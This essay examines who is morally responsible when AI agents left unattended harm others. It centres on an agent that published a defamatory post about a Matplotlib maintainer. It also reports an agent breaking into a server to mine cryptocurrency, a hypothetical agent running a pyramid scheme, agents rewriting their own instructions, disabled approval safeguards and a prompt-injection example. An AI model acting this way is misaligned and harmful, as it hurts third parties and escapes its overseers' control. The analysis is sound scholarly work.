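# Responsibility for harm done by AI agents that users start and leave unattended

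## What happens when a user starts an AI agent and leaves

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and carrying out its own actions. A user gives it a goal, grants it access to accounts or tools, starts it, and can then leave. If the agent harms a third person in a way the user neither ordered nor expected, people disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible. Some argue that nobody is, because the user and the companies behind the software lacked the control and foresight that blame requires, and the agent is not the kind of thing one can blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this situation a *responsibility gap* in 2004. Others reply that the user is responsible for having started the agent at all, that the companies are responsible, or that the gap is real but tolerable.

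### The Matplotlib case

In February 2026 this kind of harm happened to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Matplotlib is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Its maintainers review changes that outsiders propose, and they accept new code only if a human who understands it vouches for it. An account named MJ Rathbun, which belonged to an AI agent, submitted a request to add a speed improvement. Shambaugh closed the request, a decision he calls routine in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

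The agent then went through his past contributions, searched the web for personal information about him, and published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. The post attributed the rejection to prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, and it presented invented details as fact. The code itself mattered little. Shambaugh explained in a follow-up that the maintainers had set the task aside for human beginners and later judged the speed gain too fragile to accept from anyone. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly from people who had read its blog and not the full exchange.

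The agent's user (Shambaugh writes "operator") came forward anonymously some days later, in a statement that Shambaugh published. The user described the project as a social experiment. The agent's job was to find bugs in scientific open-source software, fix them and submit the fixes. It was also supposed to schedule its own reminders and blog about its work, so that the user could read along instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the user usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The user denies ordering the attack or reviewing the post before it appeared, and The Decoder, a technology news site, also reports this denial. After the attack drew angry reactions, the user told the agent to act more professionally and left it running for six days.

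The user also released SOUL.md, the text file that set out the agent's character and principles. It contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!" and a rule against being an asshole, but no instruction to attack anyone. The user may not have written every line, because OpenClaw, the free program that ran the agent, lets agents edit this file. The user could not tell when "Don't stand down" was added.

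It is unclear how much of this to believe. Shambaugh's informed guess is that there is a 75% chance the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance the user ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance a human was posing as an AI. The activity record Shambaugh assembled shows the account at work day and night for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but much weaker evidence that nobody was directing it, since, as Shambaugh points out, the user could have sent a message at any point in those hours.

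### How such an agent works

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself, the model can only describe an action. Agent software such as OpenClaw gives the model a list of tools (a web browser, an email account, a command line), scans its output for a request to use one, runs the tool, and returns the result to the model as more text. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the agent takes in new information, adds it to the model's input, works out a next step, executes that step through a tool, and reads the result before starting again.

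Shambaugh had no transcript of MJ Rathbun's session, but a few turns of the loop may have gone like this. A scheduled reminder fires, and the software sends the model its instruction files and a note to check for replies on GitHub, where Matplotlib's code is hosted. The model outputs a command to fetch the replies, which returns a closed request with Shambaugh's reason for closing it. The model now has a goal it has failed to reach, a file with the words "Don't stand down", a standing instruction to blog about its work, and a tool that publishes to the blog. If the user's statement is true, no human chose any step after that.

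The agent's memory is also stored in files. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up several OpenClaw agents and had twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. They report that the software gives the model its instruction files at every turn, along with long-term notes and daily logs, and that the agent can rewrite all of these files, including its own operating instructions. The agent can act with nobody present because a "heartbeat" wakes it, every 30 minutes by default, to go through a checklist, and because scheduled jobs run at set times.

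The researchers observed that the agents hardly ever used these mechanisms to continue working alone. They kept asking their humans for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Bugs in the scheduler may have caused some of this, and the observation covers only models from early 2026. But if MJ Rathbun had the same tendency, its independence was partly the user's doing, because the user told it "you respond, dont ask me".

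Text from other people, such as web pages, emails and comments, reaches the model in the same stream as the user's instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants hostile text that the agent treats as an instruction, for instance an email with a line ordering any AI assistant to forward the owner's invoices to a certain address. The person who intended the harm is then neither the user nor the developer (the company or person that built the model or the agent software). Nobody has shown that this happened to MJ Rathbun, but its user said that it spent time early on at Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and what it read there may have ended up in its files.

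### What the user can still influence

Users can still influence what an unattended agent does through the choices they make before starting it. They write its goal and instructions, and decide what it may access and which actions need a human's consent. Shapira and colleagues ran their agents on separate rented machines, where a user can, for example, let an agent read a calendar but not change it. On a personal computer, OpenClaw can by default access every local file and password. MJ Rathbun's user gave the agent a sealed-off virtual machine and its own accounts, which protected the user's data but not the strangers the agent would write to and about.

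While the agent runs, the user can send it messages, halt it, or answer its requests for permission. According to Gruber and Hilgert, OpenClaw has a component that holds risky tool calls until a person approves them. A user who is asleep can't approve anything, so this safeguard either stops the work or has to be turned off. Much of the appeal of an unattended agent is that it can work without waiting for approval.

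A user who reads the logs after an agent has done harm can often still limit the harm by taking down a post, warning the victim and changing the instructions. OpenClaw saves full transcripts, including the agent's tool calls and traces of the model's reasoning, in a hidden folder on the machine where it runs. Anyone reading MJ Rathbun's transcripts should therefore be able to tell whether the user ordered the attack, and perhaps who wrote which line of SOUL.md, but only the user was in a position to publish them. Rerunning the agent cannot replace the transcripts because, as Gruber and Hilgert stress, the same input may lead to different actions each time.

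MJ Rathbun's account posted a comment disputing that the operator is responsible, arguing that a boss can warn or dismiss a subordinate while an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. Shambaugh reproduces the comment and considers it confused. It is wrong about the options, since an operator can also revoke the agent's accounts or switch it off.

### Three degrees of autonomy

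How much a user leaves the AI to decide matters, as well as how long the user is away. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of autonomy using variants of one story. At the low degree, a user tells an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, setting both the goal and the means. At the medium degree, the user tells the AI only to make money, and the AI chooses hacking. At the high degree, the AI also sets the goal. It infers that wealth would increase its influence in society and hacks the banks to get money.

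Someone who starts an agent and leaves will usually have set just the goal, because choosing the means step by step would require staying. MJ Rathbun sits a little awkwardly in that middle degree. Its user had also prescribed some means, the blog among them. And one can read the attack in two ways, as a means of getting the code accepted or as the pursuit of something new, such as punishing the person who had refused it. The second reading gains strength if the agent had rewritten its own principles beforehand. (To write that an agent "chooses" or "pursues" something is to describe what it does. Whether it has intentions is a separate dispute.)

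Other scales measure something different. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, sorts scales by whether they grade the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade the user's role. Their scale runs from the operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help, through collaborator, consultant and approver to the observer. They treat the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has low autonomy on their scale if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only call a calculator may run all day unsupervised. This matters for responsibility because, if somebody chose the level, the absence of a human at the crucial moment results from that person's choice.

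### What "responsible" can mean

The question of who was responsible for the attack on Shambaugh includes several questions, one of which is who caused it. The user did, in the sense that without the user there would have been no agent. But the model's developer and the programmers of OpenClaw also helped cause it, and so did Shambaugh by closing the request, though nobody would blame him for that. Knowing who caused the attack therefore tells us very little about who was responsible for it.

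A *duty to prevent harm* exists before anything has gone wrong. A dog's owner, for example, has one even while the dog is asleep. Someone is *blameworthy* if a fault, such as malice, recklessness or carelessness, makes it fitting to blame them. Someone is *answerable* if they owe others an account of their reasons and their part in the harm, though they may turn out to have done nothing wrong. MJ Rathbun's user gave part of such an account, but did so anonymously and didn't mention the six days. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate or an exposure to legal penalty. The law sometimes imposes it on people whom no one blames, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's mistake.

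A person or organisation can have one of these kinds of responsibility without another. A deployer, meaning an organisation that puts an agent to work or offers it to others, might owe compensation for a harm that none of its staff could have prevented. A user might deserve blame for spiteful instructions that by luck never hurt anyone. So the claim that "no one is responsible" is uninformative unless it is clear which kind of responsibility is meant. Most of the philosophical argument is about blameworthiness.

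Traditionally, a person is blameworthy only if they meet two conditions. The *control condition* is that they had suitable control over what happened. The *knowledge condition* is that they knew, or should have known, what might happen. If the brakes on a well-serviced car fail without warning, the driver meets neither condition and is not to blame. But a driver who skipped the service is to blame, even if they also couldn't stop the car at the moment of the crash.

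Whether a user who leaves an agent unattended meets both conditions depends on what counts as "suitable" control and what the user must have been able to foresee. MJ Rathbun's user had no control if that means choosing the harmful step, but had plenty if it means being able to prevent the step, by withholding the blog or requiring approval for posts. Hardly anyone would have predicted an attack on this maintainer over this piece of code, but it is much less surprising that an agent with strong opinions, a blog and no one reviewing its posts might publish something nasty about somebody. Much of the disagreement about responsibility gaps is about which of these readings is right.

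### When a harm leaves a gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, even though no one meets the conditions for responsibility. An accident that is no one's fault isn't necessarily a responsibility gap. Suppose a gale blows down a healthy tree, which its owner had checked that spring, and the tree crushes a parked car. No one is at fault, but it doesn't seem that anyone should be, because the car's owner has simply had bad luck.

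The harm has to look like more than bad luck, and with agents two features tend to make it look that way. First, the harm can resemble a wrong that a person would commit. The attack on Shambaugh singled him out, drew on research into his life and spread falsehoods about him, and a human who did the same would plainly deserve blame. Second, the harm arose from an arrangement that someone had set up for their own purposes, at a risk to people who had no say in it. These features may not be enough. If there is no mind behind the post, perhaps it is more like a falling tree than libel, and the sense that there must be a culprit is a habit carried over from dealing with people.

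Failing to find the responsible person is a separate problem. For days nobody knew who ran the agent MJ Rathbun, and Shambaugh calls for rules that would let victims trace an agent to its operator. Such rules would help with anonymity but not with a responsibility gap in the strict sense, which would remain even if everyone knew the user's name and could read every log.

Whether the Matplotlib case contains a responsibility gap depends on unsettled facts. If the user ordered the attack, the agent was a tool for harassment and there is no gap. If the user wrote the combative lines in SOUL.md, the attack was, in Shambaugh's view, a predictable result of negligence or apathy, and the user is to blame for carelessness but not malice. A gap is most plausible if the agent gradually became belligerent by editing the file itself. Even then, the user would be partly at fault for telling it not to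 ask and for leaving it running after the damage was done. A better test would be a case without these faults, in which a user writes sober instructions, grants only the access the task needs and checks on the agent at sensible intervals, but finds one morning that it has published an attack on a stranger.

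## The argument that no one is responsible

### Matthias's argument from control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from an ordinary rule about machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as its manufacturer specified, and otherwise the manufacturer is. For example, someone who burns their house down with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is to blame.

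Matthias thinks the rule makes sense because responsibility follows control. An operating manual describes what the machine will do in normal use, so the operator can predict it and use it to carry out their own decisions. (For a candle, common knowledge does the job of a manual.) By supplying the manual, the manufacturer hands control to the operator, and responsibility goes with it. The trouble starts when nobody can write such a manual. In numbered form, the argument runs:

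1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. To have enough control, a person must be able to predict what the machine will do, which an operating manual normally makes possible.
3. If a machine goes on learning while in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
4. So neither of them has enough control to be responsible for what it does.

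Matthias borrows his idea of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, and takes it to include both knowing the particular facts surrounding one's action and being free to choose among alternatives. His first premise therefore combines the control condition with the knowledge condition. He also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, so it is often unclear whether he means that the maker deserves no blame or that the maker owes no compensation.

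In one of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Matthias says nobody is responsible for this, and society bears the cost as it does with other accidents. He then imagines a vehicle that steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records roughly how hard each stretch was, and avoids ground that looks difficult. It also falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that led it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle was acting on experience it had gathered on Mars.

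In another example, an elevator in an office tower adjusts its own parameters to the traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he or she misses a meeting and suffers a considerable loss. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the algorithm will eventually minimise overall waiting times, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings. He sets this aside as "a different point", but much of the later debate is about whether it is the main point.

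Matthias gives the example of a robot pet, an improved version of Sony's robot dog AIBO. It learns that galloping saves battery power, and it runs into a small child. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents who switched the robot on, or nobody is responsible. The parents are the closest thing in his paper to the user of an AI agent, but he makes no separate argument about them.

He does discuss software agents, which he says act outside the "observation horizon" of their creator. The creator may not learn of a fault until much later, and so may be unable to step in. This fits a user who is asleep while an agent publishes a blog post. But the operator of a Mars vehicle can't avoid the delay because of the distance, whereas the user of an AI agent largely chooses it by deciding how often to check on the agent.

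An obvious objection is that we can predict learning machines statistically. Matthias replies in another footnote that even if 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help with the question of responsibility. That reply seems hasty, since hardly anyone who takes a risk has a guarantee. Some of his critics argue that foreseeing a type of harm (a child may get hurt) is enough for responsibility, even without foreseeing the particular instance (this child, this afternoon).

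The four steps also don't establish a responsibility gap. Matthias isn't troubled that nobody is responsible for the loss of the remote-controlled vehicle, so he needs a reason to be more troubled by the loss of the self-steering one. He mentions that such cases are becoming more common, that society can't do without these machines, and that the gap threatens the consistency of our morality. None of this shows that someone ought to be responsible in any particular case.

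### Sparrow's killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, because killing people without this treats them like vermin. He imagines an aircraft, flown by an AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing malfunctioned, and the AI had reasons for what it did, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human had done it, we would charge them with a war crime. Sparrow then considers who could be responsible when an AI does it.

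The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, those who deploy it take on the risk. And the more the weapon learns from experience, the less its choices reflect the original programming. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The military prefers to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders an artillery strike accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow grants that this reasoning may be good enough if the weapon's "autonomy" just means that it is sometimes unpredictable. But if these weapons really choose their own targets, as they are supposed to, the officer's order influences what happens without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer.

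The machine is the last candidate for responsibility. Sparrow thinks we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, so it must be able to suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that machines will ever meet this condition. If one did, it would be a moral person, and sending it into battle would no longer spare us the loss of soldiers. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls Sparrow's argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

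Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them, but they don't understand enough to deserve punishment. They fall between a tool, whose user is responsible, and a moral agent, who is responsible for themselves. This is a problem even when children are reliable, and sending a child assassin may be a more reliable way to kill a particular person than dropping a bomb from a great height. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to enter the same middle position and stay there.

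He concludes that using them would be unethical. This conclusion is slightly at odds with the rest of the argument, because an officer who deploys such a weapon anyway has then done something wrong and seems to deserve blame, at least for the decision to deploy it.

The concession about artillery matters more for AI agents. Matthias's argument requires only that the machine be unpredictable. Sparrow thinks the commander may still be responsible for a machine that is merely unpredictable, and that a responsibility gap arises only when the machine chooses in some stronger sense, which he admits he can't fully explain. So someone who believes that today's agents are merely hard to predict can agree with Sparrow and still hold the user responsible.

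### From an instruction to a crime

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) describes how the problem might arise with a present-day agent. A user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent has payment details and an account on Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers. It plans a pyramid scheme, sets up the accounting, and hires people to establish a company, arrange financing and organise meetings. Within weeks the scheme is running, and the agent has generated a fringe religion to inspire followers. The user is shocked to discover this on returning.

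The user chose a lawful goal and gave the agent access that many lawful businesses would need. The model then chose the scheme and divided it into tasks while nobody was reading the plan. The freelancers each did a job that may have looked harmless. English law calls someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime an *innocent agent*. Krook's example is a man who gave his wife a poisoned apple, which she passed to their child. The court convicted only the husband of murder. The wife had been used by a guilty person, but the freelancers were directed by software, which was started by a user who wanted money and built by a developer who had never heard of the scheme.

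With Sparrow's additions, the argument for this case is:

1. A person is responsible for the fraud only if they had enough control over the agent's committing it.
2. Enough control requires being able to predict that the agent would do this.
3. The user, the developer and the freelancers could not predict it.
4. The agent is not the kind of thing that can be responsible.
5. Someone ought to be responsible, because the victims lost their money to what would plainly be a crime if a person had planned it.

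If all five are true, there is a responsibility gap.

Krook reaches a similar conclusion from criminal law, where a conviction usually requires a guilty act and a guilty mind, and neither the user nor the developer intended a crime. A lack of intent doesn't by itself rule out moral blame, since we often blame people for carelessness without supposing that they intended the result. Krook also considers negligence, which depends on what an ordinary person would have foreseen. A user who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write one and send it, and so might be responsible if the email is defamatory. A pyramid scheme would be harder to foresee because it is much further from the instruction.

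Krook works through five scenarios with four parties in each (user, agent, developer, freelancer) and counts nine of the twenty results as "not liable". Five of the nine are for the AI agent, which is never liable, and in one scenario the user escapes liability because nobody can identify them, so the nine results are not nine gaps in responsibility. In the pyramid scheme scenario, everyone escapes liability, provided that the freelancers suspected nothing.

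Krook cites two incidents that support the claim that agents do things nobody ordered. One is the attack on Shambaugh. In the other, an agent built by the Chinese company Alibaba broke into a server during training to mine cryptocurrency, which was not part of its instructions. The incidents also weaken the claim that nobody could have predicted such behavior, and Krook accepts that users will become easier to hold responsible as the dangers become common knowledge.

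Shapira and colleagues also consider the person whose message triggered the harmful act, who may not be the agent's owner. They leave open whether this person, the owner or the deploying organisation should be held responsible.

### What changes when the model no longer learns

Matthias wrote about machines that change their own rules while in use. The language model inside one of today's agents usually doesn't do this, because its *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns input into output, stay the same however long the agent runs. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), such a model retains nothing beyond its current input unless someone adds external memory.

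Agent software lets an agent change while its model's weights stay fixed. MJ Rathbun, for example, could change a great deal by rewriting the files containing its instructions for how to behave. For this reason, *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) counts the text currently in the model's context as part of the agent's internal state. One of Matthias's examples, the self-steering Mars vehicle, is similar because it adds pictures and estimates to a database while its program could stay the same. His elevator is a worse match because it alters its own parameters.

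The premise that nobody can predict the machine still holds for language models, but for different reasons, and it is weaker in some places. Matthias argued that nobody can fully check a machine that learns on the job, because it is always changing. The developer of a language model can test the same weights that users will run, but not with every user's files, tools and incoming mail. Matthias also excused makers because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. A model with fixed weights isn't changing them by trial and error when it sets up a pyramid scheme, so developers need another excuse, perhaps that nobody knows how to train a model that never does such things.

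The user's position changes too. Matthias contrasted neural networks, whose contents nobody can read, with older programs built from explicit rules, which people can inspect and correct. An agent's weights are unreadable, but its memory is often plain text. MJ Rathbun's user could have opened SOUL.md on any day, but couldn't have told from the file how the model would act on a line like "Don't stand down". The user also chooses the agent's tools, while the people waiting for Matthias's elevator had no comparable choice.

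I think the premise about manuals changes most.

Users have no document that specifies what an agent will do in response to a given instruction. Krook mentions OpenAI's Model Spec, but that describes how the company intends its models to behave. A model that organises a fraud departs from that intention. Under the ordinary rule Matthias started with, the manufacturer is responsible when a machine departs from its specification, so one could accept his rule and conclude that the developer never handed over control. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a case the rule does not cover, in which an agent's owner dies and the agent keeps running with no operator.

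### A mathematical version

Tibebu and Shemtaga turn the gap argument into a theorem about groups of humans and AI agents. They lay down four conditions for a fair way of assigning responsibility:

- Nobody is responsible for an outcome they did not help cause.
- Nobody's share of responsibility is larger than their ability to foresee the outcome.
- At least one party has a share that is more than trivial.
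- The shares add up to the whole.

They then measure how independent each AI agent is. *Epistemic autonomy* is one minus the fraction of the information in the agent's beliefs that its human supervisor's beliefs also carry. *Executive autonomy* is the probability that the agent acts outside what the supervisor would approve. The theorem is that if the product of the two is above a certain threshold for every AI agent in the group, and humans and agents influence each other in a loop, no assignment of responsibility to individuals meets all four conditions. Roughly, foresight limits each share of responsibility, and with enough autonomy the limits are too low for the shares to add up to the whole.

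The theorem makes the choice of premises clear, but it doesn't establish whether we should accept them. Someone who thinks some harms are just accidents will reject the condition that the shares add up to the whole. Someone who thinks a person can be fully responsible for the bad result of a gamble will reject the ceiling. The theorem also may not cover a user who starts an agent and leaves, because that user is no longer part of any loop, though the people the agent deals with may be.

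### Four gaps

So far "responsible" has mostly meant "blameworthy". *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that AI threatens four kinds of responsibility, and that Matthias described only one of the resulting gaps.

A *culpability gap* occurs when people have a legitimate excuse for a harm because they couldn't predict or prevent it. One example is an avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could have foreseen. Matthias and Sparrow describe this kind of gap.

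In a *moral accountability gap*, people can't explain their actions and reasons to each other. A doctor who relies on an AI system may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. MJ Rathbun's user could explain why the agent had a blog, but perhaps not why it attacked Shambaugh. Moral accountability is close to what the previous section called answerability.

A *public accountability gap* arises when public bodies can't give citizens the explanation they are owed for a decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention private contractors who could not or would not explain errors in the software that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. A hobbyist's agent doesn't raise this problem, but an agent that a city government leaves to process housing applications would.

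An *active responsibility gap* concerns the duty to prevent harm before it happens. The people who build or use a system may not realise that they have this duty, or may lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. One example is a manager who sincerely believes that a product's effects on privacy are someone else's responsibility. A user who has never considered that an agent might write to strangers is in a similar position.

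These gaps do not always occur together. If a user ought to have known that supervising the agent was their job, failing to realise it may itself be a fault. In that case, the active responsibility gap helps explain why there is no culpability gap. The gaps can also arise without a machine that learns. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point to corporations and bureaucracies, where a harm can result from so many small contributions that no individual is to blame, which philosophers call the *problem of many hands*. This suggests that freezing the model's weights, or even making the model perfectly predictable to its developer, would not remove every gap.

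### Rival theories of responsibility

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), think the debate has made little progress because its participants disagree about what responsibility is. They trace the disagreement to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, which drew attention to *reactive attitudes* such as resentment and gratitude.

On one view, a person must *be* responsible before it is right to resent them, and this requires capacities such as control and knowledge. Our reactions are at best evidence of the person's responsibility, which doesn't depend on them. On the other view, which many philosophers find in Strawson, our practice of *holding* people responsible comes first, and to be responsible is to be someone towards whom reactions such as resentment are fitting. The reactions have to be fitting, and not just common, because toddlers wouldn't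 become responsible if most people began to resent them.

Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors by the language they use. Robert Sparrow and Heather Roff start from capacities and believe there is a responsibility gap. John Danaher, Steven Kraaijeveld and Johannes Himmelreich also start from capacities but do not conclude that there is such a gap (Danaher worries about a separate "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but find no suitable target). Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from our practices and see no responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who starts from practices and believes in the gap. That makes sense, because for someone who starts from practices, a new technology that upsets them is a reason to adjust them.

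Matthias isn't among the seven, and he would be hard to place because he cites Strawson's attitudes when he defines responsibility but then argues entirely from control. The sorting also rests on a small sample and on a reading of each author's vocabulary, so it is more useful for describing the debate than for proving what causes the deadlock. And it can't explain the dispute between Sparrow and Himmelreich, who agree that responsibility depends on control. Himmelreich argues that a commander who doesn't control a particular harm can still control the risk of it.

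Experiments have found that people are often willing to blame robots. This is a difficulty for views that start from our practices and hold that our reactions help to settle who is responsible. A defender of such a view has to explain why blaming robots is not fitting, or accept that robots can be responsible after all.

### Which premise each reply denies

Critics of the gap argument reject different premises, and some of their replies are compatible. For instance, one could hold that nobody deserves blame for the pyramid scheme and that the user still owes the victims an explanation.

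| Reply | What it has to deny |
|---|---|
| The user is responsible for starting the agent | That control and foresight must reach the particular harmful act. Control over the risk, and foresight of the type of harm, are enough. |
| Someone must answer for the harm even without fault | That every kind of responsibility requires control. This reply can accept that nobody is blameworthy. |
| The developer or an organisation is responsible | That the developer lacked enough control, or that only individual people can be responsible. |
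| The agent is responsible | That a machine cannot be a fitting target of blame or punishment. |
| Our practices can adapt | That facts about control settle who is responsible before we look at how people hold one another responsible. |
| The gap is real but tolerable | That someone ought to be responsible for every harm of this kind. This reply can accept all the other premises. |
| Users can foresee and control more than they admit | That the harm was unpredictable, which is a factual claim about agents and their users. |

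A law that makes users or companies pay for harm regardless of fault is consistent with all of these premises, because someone can owe compensation without being to blame.

The premise most open to challenge is that responsibility requires control over the particular act. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss an assistant that handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour. Its owner delegated the work so as not to have to control each message. They argue that if responsibility required such control, there would be a gap "by construction", however carefully or carelessly the owner had set up the assistant. A defender of Matthias can accept this and say that the gap is an unavoidable result of delegating to such a machine. But on this premise, a user who wrote "Don't stand down" and left for a week is no more responsible than one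 who wrote sober instructions and checked the logs every evening.

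## The reply that the user is responsible for the decision to start the agent

One way to avoid that result is to stop requiring that the user had control over the agent's particular act. The user freely chose to start the agent, and could have given it fewer tools, told it to ask before acting, or not started it at all. According to this reply, that is enough control for the user to be responsible.

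*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, supports the reply with the example of a driver who has epilepsy. The driver knows that a seizure is possible, drives anyway, has a seizure within minutes and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver has no control over the car during the seizure but still seems responsible, because they knew about the risk, could weigh it against their wish to drive, and chose to get in.

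Driving when one is likely to have a seizure is wrong even on days when nothing happens. Suppose instead that medication has prevented a driver's seizures for ten years and a doctor has confirmed that the driver is safe on the road. If the driver has a seizure anyway, hardly anyone would blame them, though they chose to drive just as freely. So losing control is no excuse if one was at fault for risking it, but the example doesn't clearly show that simply starting something is enough to make one responsible. People who defend the reply disagree about whether it is.

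### Tracing a harm back to an earlier choice

*Tracing* means holding a person responsible for a later harm because their earlier free choice led to it. The standard example is a drunk driver who hits a child in the road. The driver may have been unable to control the car or notice the child, but is responsible because of what they did earlier. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, points out that the driver chose both to drink, which caused the loss of control, and to get into the car despite it.

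The user of an AI agent can also make both choices, by turning off approval requests and then starting the agent and going to bed. MJ Rathbun's user gave up control by writing "you respond, dont ask me" and still kept the agent running.

Tracing can also place responsibility on someone other than the one who does the harm. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) note in *Artificial agents* that a person who sabotages a car may be responsible for the crash even though someone else is driving.

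Tracing applies the control and knowledge conditions to an earlier moment. Someone who drives after unknowingly drinking from a spiked glass has no earlier fault to trace back to. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also describe a sober driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes. She got into the car as voluntarily as the drunk driver did, but she isn't to blame. So to blame a user, we have to find something wrong with starting the agent or with how the user set it up.

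A user who is at fault for starting an agent is usually said to be reckless or negligent. A *reckless* person knows about a serious risk to others and takes it without a good enough reason. A *negligent* person falls below the standard of care they owe to others, often without realising it. A user is reckless if they know their agent has already insulted two strangers and let it keep writing to strangers unsupervised. A user who connects an agent to a work mailbox without ever wondering whom it might write to is negligent. Blame for negligence is harder to justify, because this user never decided to endanger anyone. It is usually justified on the grounds that a reasonable person in the same position would have thought about the risk.

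### What the user has to foresee

Foreseeing a *token* means foreseeing one particular harm, such as the attack on Shambaugh. Foreseeing a *type* of harm means knowing that harm of that kind may occur, for example, that an agent with a blog may publish something damaging about a real person.

We normally hold people responsible for a harm if they could have foreseen that kind of harm, even if they couldn't have foreseen the details. Someone who throws bricks off a roof is responsible for hitting a passerby even without knowing who was below. Similarly, the handbook chapter argues that the occupant of a self-driving car can't know when or where it will crash, but that the kinds of accident it can have are limited, and the occupant should know that they include hitting a cyclist.

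It's hard to decide how broad the type may be. If it's enough to foresee that something might go wrong, then everyone counts as having foreseen every harm. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that people who go on holiday know they might be mugged or die in a plane crash, but aren't responsible if it happens. The parallel with agents isn't close, because the travellers are the victims and, in the mugging, there is a mugger to blame. But a vague awareness of danger can't be enough to make someone responsible. And if the type is very narrow, it becomes a token and the gap comes back.

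One way to choose a description is to ask whether the user could have used it to decide what to do differently. A user who knows that an agent "might publish something nasty about someone" has a reason to review posts before they go out, but "something might go wrong" doesn't suggest any particular precaution. In Krook's example, the user who asked for "lots of money" could hardly have foreseen a pyramid scheme with its own religion, but could have foreseen that an agent with payment details might spend money or hire people in ways the user would reject. A spending limit, or a rule that a human approves every hire, would probably have stopped the scheme even if the user hadn't foreseen it.

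On this test, users can foresee much more than the gap argument allows, though not everything. An agent could still do harm in a way that no sensible precaution would prevent, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

### Control over a risk

Johannes Himmelreich accepts the principle that responsibility requires control but disputes what people control. He writes that a military commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if the commander gave that order and wouldn't occur otherwise.

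Himmelreich imagines a commander who sends a drone to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, without staying in contact. The commander doesn't control whether the drone bombs one particular target, because in similar situations it would pick another target or none. But the commander does control whether the drone is deployed and bombs some target or none, which Himmelreich calls a *probabilistic outcome*. This broader outcome includes every situation in which the drone bombs the particular target, so that bombing can happen only if the commander gives the order.

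"Some target or none" rules out only leaving the drone at home, so controlling this outcome is little more than controlling whether to deploy. That may be enough for Himmelreich, since he thinks that deploying the drone is taking a risk and that one can be responsible for taking a risk. He compares the commander to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies, but is obviously responsible. However, the machine is certain to kill someone, while almost everything an email agent might do is harmless, so we can't tell from the comparison how much responsibility comes with starting an email agent.

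Himmelreich's example of a mountain rescue is closer. A commander sends rangers to rescue an injured climber who will otherwise die. Everyone knows the rescue is dangerous, and the climber and one ranger are killed. Himmelreich thinks the commander has to answer for the decision, but is to blame only if it was reckless or negligent.

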